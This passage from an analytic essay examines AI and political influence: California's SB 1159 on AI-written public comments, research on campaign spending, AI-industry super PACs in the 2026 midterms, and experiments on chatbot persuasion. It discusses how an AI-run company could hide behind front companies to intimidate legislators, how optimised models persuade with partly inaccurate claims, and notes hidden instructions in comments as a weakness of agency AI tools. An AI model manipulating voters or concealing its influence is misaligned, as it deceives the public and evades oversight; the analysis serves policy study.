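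California has tried a different approach. Its governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, after nobody in either chamber voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), establishes that an AI system is not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would.

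The ban might not have applied to the Los Angeles campaign that helped to inspire it. If, as CiviClick says, no AI wrote the letters, any false comments would have broken the rule only if AI had helped to fake them in some other way. Other laws against fraud or impersonation might apply, and lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate. The section that creates the ban sets no penalty of its own.

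The law leaves a larger gap for automated actors, much like the one in Idaho's ban on AI personhood. The law's definition of a person still includes corporations and limited liability companies, so an AI-run company could argue that it was commenting in its own name. But the legislature wrote that it meant to include only entities "capable of genuine participation in democratic governance", and a court might decide that a company with no people in it doesn't qualify. An AI-run company with human owners would have a much better case.

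Disclosure would be more useful if it covered money as well as AI. An agency that knew who Klink's client was, and how many people CiviClick had contacted to get 20,000 replies, could have judged the emails fairly well without knowing who or what had written them. Lobbying rules don't reliably require this information to be disclosed. In 2023 Sanders and Schneier cited a scorecard showing that nine states did not require lobbyists to report their pay, and noted that many states exempt public testimony from lobbying disclosure. A rule requiring the organisers of large comment campaigns to name their funders would apply equally to human, AI-assisted and fully automated campaigns, though a front company could still hide the original source of the money.

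Some agencies are considering software to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This seems the weakest of the safeguards. Detectors miss some AI-written comments and flag some human ones, and they work less well when a person has edited a model's draft. A screen would also discard comments from citizens who used AI for good reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that generative AI has helped people take part by drafting comments. An agency that discards AI-written comments could also miss valid corrections, such as evidence that it has miscalculated the cost of a rule.

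Agencies already use AI to read comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, while the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Federal law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is difficult if an important step happens inside a model whose reasoning nobody can check. A commenter could also hide instructions to the model in a comment, a known weakness of such systems.

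Another drawback of counting supporters and opponents is that it treats comments like votes, so a flood of fake letters would change the totals in an official's summary even if none of them contained a new argument. Software that grouped comments by argument, and showed an official one good example of each, would be much harder to manipulate through volume, because it would reduce 20,000 versions of a complaint about the price of water heaters to one.

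## Whether campaign money changes who is elected

Lobbyists and comment campaigns try to influence officials already in office, while campaign donors try to influence who gets elected. If money can change who wins, an AI system with enough of it could help elect legislators who already agree with it, and would then have less persuading to do.

Better-funded candidates usually win. In the 2026 US midterms, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026), a tracker that uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. But donors who want an ally in Congress prefer to give to candidates who are already ahead. Incumbents also raise more than challengers because they have donor lists, familiar names and committee seats that interest companies, and most of them would win without the extra money.

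A simple comparison of spending and votes can understate the effect of money as well as overstate it, because incumbents raise and spend more when they face a serious challenger and hardly campaign when their seats are safe. In the 1970s the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that US House incumbents who spent more tended to do worse, presumably because they were in more danger of losing.

National swings also affect election results. By PaidForPolitics' count, all of the $281.5 million that WinSenate, a Democratic group, spent on decided general-election races backed the winner, compared with 3% of the $345.1 million spent by SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart. Democrats had a very good year, which explains the gap far better than any difference in advertising quality.

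### Studies that separate money from popularity

One way around these biases is to compare elections in which the same two candidates face each other. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), by the economist Steven Levitt, does this for US House races. The candidates' talents and the district's loyalties change little between the two races, so a change in the vote is more likely to come from a change in spending. Levitt found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, added only about a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. Earlier studies had put the effect of challengers' spending roughly ten times higher. Rematches are unusual races, though, because few badly beaten challengers run again.

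*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to a random half of a list of voters, and a survey then asks both halves whom they support. The difference between the halves is the persuasion effect, the average change that the message causes. In general elections, the average effect was about zero. For phone calls and doorstep visits in the last two months before an election, Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact won over about one voter in 800.

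They found some exceptions. Contact long before an election changed minds, but the change faded. Contact also worked in a few races where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would object to it. Campaigns also moved votes in primaries and ballot measures. Party loyalty probably explains most of this pattern. By October of a general election, nearly all voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes that. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and many voters know little about any of them.

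Few of the 49 experiments tested television, where much of the money goes. Each also measured the effect of one more message on top of whatever both sides were already doing, so a campaign that stopped advertising while its rival continued might still lose votes. The review covers only persuasion, but money can also pay to get supporters to the polls.

Campaign money seems to have more effect on elections outside the United States. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote* (2022), Yasmine Bekkouche, Julia Cagé and Edgard Dewitte studied French legislative and British general elections from 1993 to 2017. To separate the effect of money from that of popularity, they used a 1995 French law that banned company donations. Candidates who had depended on those donations lost them, while other candidates lost little, and neither group had chosen the change. More spending per voter consistently raised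 a candidate's share of the vote, though the effect was much smaller for extreme parties than for mainstream ones. An earlier version by Bekkouche and Cagé, which covered only France, estimated that an extra vote cost about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones.

Those prices don't apply to the United States. At €6 a vote, the roughly $8 million that one AI super PAC spent against a New York candidate in 2026 would have moved more votes than the district has residents. France caps candidates' spending and bans paid political advertising on television during campaigns, so an extra leaflet there may be one of the few that a voter sees, while in an expensive American race it arrives with dozens of others.

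Spending also seems to matter more in races that voters hardly follow. *Citizens United* struck down bans on companies' independent spending in some states but changed nothing in states that had no ban. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared state house races in the two groups before and after the ruling, and found that it raised Republicans' chances of winning by about four percentage points. The ruling also freed unions to spend, so this is the net effect of the rule change and doesn't cleanly measure the effect of a given sum. Still, this kind of spending would be open to an American AI-run company, and the result suggests that such a company would get more for its money in a state legislature than in the US Senate.

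### What spending limits do

Brazil introduced limits on campaign spending for its 2016 mayoral elections. Before an adjustment for inflation, the limit in each town was 70% of what the highest-spending candidate had spent there in 2012, or 100,000 reais, whichever was higher. Towns below the point where the formula switches therefore all had the same limit, while above it the limit rose with past spending. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão used this switch as a test in *Money and Politics* (2022), comparing similar towns near it.

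Stricter limits drew more candidates into the race, and the candidates were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. Fewer incumbents won another term, which implies that unlimited money had been protecting them. The limits changed who held office, but in the short run the researchers found no significant improvement in public services such as schools and health care, so newcomers with less money do not necessarily govern differently.

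Mayoral races in small Brazilian towns are very different from a US Senate race, and the limits applied to candidates' own campaigns. Brazil's Supreme Court had also banned corporate donations in 2015. That ban covered every town, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may have made the limits easier to enforce.

The United States can't copy this policy without a change in constitutional law, because the Supreme Court struck down mandatory spending limits in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Parties can't stop outside groups from running advertisements and can only make the money embarrassing. Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee will bar presidential candidates from its 2028 debates unless they denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and political nonprofits.

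### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

People and the companies they run gave the money that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms, and people chose which candidates to support. As far as anyone knows, no AI system decided to fund a campaign that year. The midterms are still the best recent test of what a wealthy interest with a direct stake in AI law can achieve in elections.

The industry split into two camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national standard. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has a similar pair of committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's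 Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

Voters could easily have missed what either camp stood for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups did the same in the Illinois primaries, where their television spots and flyers only occasionally alluded to the industries paying for them. The advertisers were trying to elect people who might feel grateful to them, and made little effort to change anyone's view of AI.

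Leading the Future, which wants less regulation, spent at least $54 million. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 (about 85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (about 59%) won.

But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, which can push a donor's win rate close to 100%. Sledge calculated from FEC records that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future did badly when it took risks. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, lists Republicans the group supported in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, all of whom lost. However, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in a competitive Florida district, held his seat.

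Public First also had failures, including the $857,426 it spent supporting Moskowitz's opponent (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Its clearest successes were Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who both wrote state AI laws. Rutinel unseated a Republican in a competitive district, so his victory is much better evidence of the group's influence than a win in a safe seat would be. But Democrats flipped seats across the country that year, so he might have won without Public First.

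A winning candidate can also disappoint a donor. NDTV Profit reports two cases involving Leading the Future. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the group's main beneficiaries, also won and called for federal guardrails.

**New York's 12th district.** The most expensive fight between the two camps was June's Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the total from three AI-focused committees on his side at nearly $19 million. Outside spending totaled more than $40 million, making the race the most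 expensive House primary of the cycle, according to Sataua.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 35% to 39%. Leading the Future's money would have decided the race if it had moved slightly more than 2% of voters from Bores to Lasher, which is plausible in a primary. But Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and the money behind him might have had just as large an effect. Some of his supporters think the attacks helped him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Calvin, a critic of Leading the Future, as saying that the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin has an interest in saying so, and there is no way to rerun the race without the money.

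The effect on policy is clearer. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law, and Fortune (2026) reports that he promised to pursue the same regulatory agenda. The candidate Leading the Future targeted lost, but the group still faces opposition on policy. Public First didn't get the champion it wanted either. A news story on the website of Encode, an advocacy group that favours regulation, cites a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the group unlikely to attack another candidate this way.

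Among competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it supported Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of the AI money spent to support her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 46.7% to 51.1%. The margin shifted about 22 points toward the Democrats from the presidential result, far more than any study suggests a few million dollars could produce or prevent.

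The money may even have hurt Graham. Sataua reports that Andrews used it against her and called her "Data Center Darline". In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so opponents can use the industry's support for a candidate in their ads. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Graham as already embattled, and Republicans lost in many places where AI companies had spent nothing, so how much the issue hurt her is a guess.

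Elon Musk, the largest donor of the cycle, whose companies include an AI developer, did no better. He gave $486 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Only two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton, who got just under 43% of the vote in the Texas Senate race. Musk later said that in hindsight he would probably have spent less.

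### Why the totals disagree

Press estimates of Leading the Future's size range from $50 million to $140 million, mostly because they include different things. In April the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check that figure because one affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

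The FEC's summary shows that the main committee received $75.98 million up to 14 October, according to Libnanews. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), which also cites FEC filings, gives $125.79 million up to 29 October, almost exactly $50 million more. Its list of donors includes $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. When a partnership gives to a committee, the committee reports the gift and then lists each partner's share in a note that should not be added to the total. Truthdig's total therefore probably counts the founders' $50 million twice. Counted once, that money and the Brockmans' $25 million account for nearly all of the FEC's figure.

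Nobody has published a full breakdown of the network's reported $54 million in spending. By mid-October the main committee had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and the summary showed no election advertising of its own. Adding those transfers to what the other committees spent would count the same money twice. By 26 October the network had spent $27.38 million on primaries and $7.4 million on general-election races, about $35 million in total. The rest of the $54 million would have to come from the campaign's last eight days, from state races such as Donalds's, which the FEC does not cover, or from other costs. The total may also include more than $5 million that Build American AI spent on advertising in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, which praised data centres without endorsing a candidate.

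| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Money Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| $125.79 million | Gifts to Leading the Future up to 29 October, probably with $50 million counted twice | Truthdig |
| $75.98 million | Receipts of Leading the Future's main committee up to 14 October | Libnanews |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending in the midterms | NDTV Profit |
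| Over $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua |

Public First's own total of $63 million is the hardest to check. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves only about $23 million for Public First. The $63 million probably includes its nonprofit's work and gifts to other committees, such as $3 million to a group supporting Wiener. Anthropic has given that nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not use the money for elections.

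Better filings would not settle everything, because a payment's first recipient may pass the money on. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. Even a group with well-known human donors and a public agenda apparently managed to do this through most of an election.

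### Fairshake and its record

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied, spends heavily against a few critics and spends smaller sums supporting many friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024 it spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York, according to The Argument. All three lost, and Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately.

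None of those defeats is good evidence that the money worked. Porter finished a distant third. Bowman lost by about 17 points in a primary where a pro-Israel group spent several times as much against him as Fairshake did. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by about 11, so he ran well ahead of his party, and it is hard to believe that he would have run much further ahead without the advertising. Perhaps the crypto money lost him the seat, but Ohio's having become a Republican state could also explain his defeat.

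Brown ran again in 2026, for the seat that JD Vance had left. Crypto groups spent about $64 million to stop him, $56.5 million of it from Fairshake. The vote shares in CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) show that he won by 4.2 points after losing his previous race by 3.8, even though crypto groups spent about 60% more against him than they had in that race. The money may have cut his margin, but the national mood mattered much more.

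Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A donor who backed the same 74 favourites and chose candidates by coin toss in the other 18 races would expect 83 wins out of 92, or 90%. Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general-election races that White counts.

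Crypto super PACs had a better record in primaries. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that supported winners. This fits the experiments, though the groups may also have been good at choosing likely winners. The super PACs also spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she won the primary and then the seat.

White's newsletter also runs Tech Influence Watch, whose election-night count combined crypto and AI money. White found in *Election results* that their primary money had achieved its aim in 80 of 88 seats, although 28% of it was on the losing side. The groups spent little in many of the races they won and heavily in a few they lost, so the seat count doesn't show where the money went.

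### The threat of spending

Fairshake may have influenced Congress even if its ads never changed an election result. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after $40 million of attack ads may decide that supporting cryptocurrency rules isn't worth the risk. According to The Argument, Fairshake's record probably made many candidates hesitate before proposing such rules. Campaign Legal Center claims more broadly that the prospect of super PAC money affects what officeholders do.

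An industry can influence many legislators by paying to attack only a few. Suppose legislators believe that an attack would cut their chance of re-election by five percentage points, and that the industry will attack one opponent in ten. Voting against the industry then lowers each legislator's chance of re-election by half a point on average. Someone who cares about the issue would accept that small loss, but many legislators don't care much about the details of crypto regulation. The five-point figure need not be accurate, because legislators act on what they believe the money can do.

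This also makes the claim hard to test, because a threat that works perfectly leaves no spending to measure. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021), by Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, avoids this problem by comparing policy in states that had to lift their bans on corporate independent spending in 2010 with policy in states that had no such ban. The states that lifted their bans adopted more corporate-friendly policies on matters that broadly affect companies' interests, but there was no shift on other issues. Legislators might have changed their votes out of fear, or voters might have elected different legislators, and the study can't fully separate the two. It covers only human spenders, but it is the best evidence that permission to spend changes policy.

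The crypto industry's experience is mixed. After the 2024 election, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against the dollar. Members of both parties supported it, as one would expect if the threat of campaign spending had worked, but many of them also favoured clear rules for an industry that was growing anyway. In September 2026 the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a larger bill the industry wanted, even though Fairshake still had a great deal of money and an election was weeks away. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026) reports that Democrats objected that the bill would let President Trump profit from his crypto businesses. Shortly after the vote, Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown, but he won.

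White thinks the defeat has weakened Fairshake's main source of power in Congress, which was fear. That seems right, but the fear had already had some effect. CryptoPotato notes that Brown himself softened toward crypto during the campaign and told the *New York Times* that it has a role in the economy. If the most prominent target of the industry's money softened, less secure legislators may have changed more.

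AI companies have a harder time making such a threat because voters care about AI. If a legislator would lose two points with voters by siding with the industry, but expects to lose only half a point from attacks by defying it, the threat fails. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will fear angry voters much more than pro-AI money. The threat might work for a technical clause that no voter has heard of.

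The industry could also prevent a federal AI law by keeping 41 senators nervous or friendly, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. After the election, a Leading the Future spokesman pointed to the 60-vote rule when he was asked about regulation. But blocking bills leaves existing state AI laws in force, so the industry can't use this tactic to get a national law that would override them.

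Human donors also get tired or embarrassed. Brockman pulled back, and in October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it and said he would not give again. An automated actor might keep funding attacks for as long as they were effective. But it would have a problem that Fairshake doesn't, because a threat works only if its targets know about it. An AI-run company could get around this by funding a super PAC with a well-known name and a declared enemy while hiding its own role behind other companies. Legislators would then fear the super PAC without knowing whose interests they were giving way to.

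## AI persuasion and public opinion

Ordinary campaign contact hardly changes votes late in a general election. One reason may be that a leaflet or a thirty-second advertisement can't respond to a voter. A chatbot can ask her what worries her, respond to it, and keep producing arguments for as long as she keeps reading. Researchers have tested this in experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total. When people are paid to talk with AI online, it changes their opinions, often by more than human persuaders can. In nearly all of these experiments, people chose which side the AI argued for, so the findings are about people using AI. An automated actor could get the same results only if it could get voters to have the same conversations, which is difficult.

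### What a percentage point means

Chatbot experiments assign participants to groups at random, as the field experiments on campaign mail do. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to argue for it. The control group chats about a neutral topic or doesn't chat at all. If the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 49, the persuasion effect is nine percentage points.

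People can move nine points on such a scale without becoming supporters. Someone who moves from 20 to 35, for example, still disagrees. Some experiments count supporters instead, and there a nine-point shift means that nine more people in every hundred ended up on that side. A count of supporters is easier to convert into votes, though someone can agree with a candidate about immigration and still not vote for her.

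### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and their average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written.

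The researchers studied which investments make a model more persuasive and found that size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points.

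The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added less than a point to the big commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike to leave much choice.

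Recording 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 at the roughly £12 an hour that the same team paid British participants in later studies. That is a small fraction of what AI super PACs spent on one New York primary, so access to a persuasive model probably won't be limited to the very rich.

Changing a model's instructions costs even less. The researchers tested eight instructions, and the one that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that work for human campaigners did worse than that basic instruction: reframing an issue in the listener's moral terms, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues,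 2024) found that people rated AI messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their politics, but a message can impress people without changing their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions and found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between models. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but the models that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move people by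 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30% of them inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign could therefore check its chatbot's facts without losing much persuasiveness, although one that cared only about results would have no reason to do so.

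### AI against human persuaders

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot with real persuasive videos, including campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the videos and never consistently more so. In the immigration experiment, it made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

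People typing live did much worse against newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, practised on real participants and earned bonuses for persuading well. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The best performers in an online persuasion tournament managed 7.2 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and random members of the public 4.7. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

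Then 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasion effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took around 95 seconds to write 54. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters fell to zero only when the researchers made the AI wait as long as a debater and write equally short messages.

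The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Each of its messages was about as persuasive as a coached debater's, but at full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false. The experiments don't cover speech, where the advantage might shrink because 300 words take about two minutes to say.

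AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Some participants talked to an AI, and others to canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and talking to the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

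### Getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured signatures on real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to child poverty, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

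The conversations that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies was the best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

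This suggests that AI may be better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents, which would help a company that wanted real residents to write to a regulator. But signing a petition is quick and free, so the result may not extend to harder actions such as turning up to vote.

### Experiments during real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the US presidential experiment, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 people rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Chatbots that argued for a participant's preferred candidate strengthened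 that preference slightly, and those that argued for the other candidate had a larger effect.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. The effects were probably smaller in the US because Americans had already made up their minds about two very famous candidates. Field experiments on campaign contact also find larger effects where voters know less. Lin and colleagues asked people how they intended to vote but did not check how they voted.

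The AI was persuasive even though participants knew it would try to persuade them. The models had instructions to rely on facts, but Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. An actor who uses someone else's model therefore gets that model's errors, which may be worse when it argues for one party than for another.

### How long the effects last

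Opinions drift back after the conversation.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Five weeks | About 40% of the new supporters; 57% on the rating scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British issues, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
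| The same experiments, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too little to tell from zero |
| The same paper, charity donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), petitions | No follow-up reported | Not known |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still remarkable for a single chat of about 14 minutes, but the decline means a campaign would want to talk to voters shortly before the election, when other campaigns are contacting them too. No one has measured what happens when people talk to the same persuasive AI every week for months. Repetition might keep the effect going, or people might get bored.

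### Getting people to talk

In all these studies, researchers paid participants to hold the conversation. Chen and colleagues measured the cost of recruiting people through ads on Meta's platforms instead of a survey company. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about five cents per conversation. Recruitment therefore made up nearly 99% of the cost, so making the model ten times cheaper to run would save hardly anything.

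Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 (0.9%) replied at least twice. Recruiting through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money, was cheapest, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by the five-point effect that remained after a month. For the first Meta campaign, that is $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. The range across the three recruitment methods was $48 to $74. They put the cost per persuaded voter for YouTube advertisements at $100, which makes AI look cheaper.

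But that comparison depends on a guess about how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14% and lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% because field experiments usually find tiny effects. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and AI would look like poor value. They also assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect outside the survey, and acknowledge that this may overstate the chatbot's effect.

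**A million contacts.** Suppose an automated actor sends a message to a million people. If 2% of them hold a real conversation, that is 20,000 people. If the conversation wins over five in every hundred, the actor gains 1,000 supporters, and if half of them drift back before election day, it is left with 500 votes:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 500

The answer is about 220 with the 0.9% response that Chen and colleagues got. Even with a 2% response, it would be about 140 if the conversations took place many months before the election and only 14% of the effect remained.

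George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 500 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have moved by 1,000 and Gore would have won. If instead 500 nonvoters had turned out for Gore, he would have lost by 37. But about six million people voted in Florida, and nobody could have known in advance that the result would be so close.

In a smaller race, the number of people willing to reply becomes the limit. A US House district has roughly 600,000 adults, so contacting all of them would produce 12,000 conversations and about 300 votes, for some $44,000 at the Meta price. The closest House race of 2024, in California, was decided by 187 votes, and only a handful of others were decided by fewer than a thousand. An actor with $8 million, which is what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores, could not win 180 times as many votes by contacting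 more people. It would have to spend the extra money on getting more of them to reply.

Ben Tappin, who worked on all three of Hackenburg's papers, makes a general version of this argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. In the experiments, AI moved opinions less than three times as far as untrained members of the public did, which fits his argument. A rich actor should therefore care more about reach than about having the most persuasive model.

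### Will the laboratory effects carry over?

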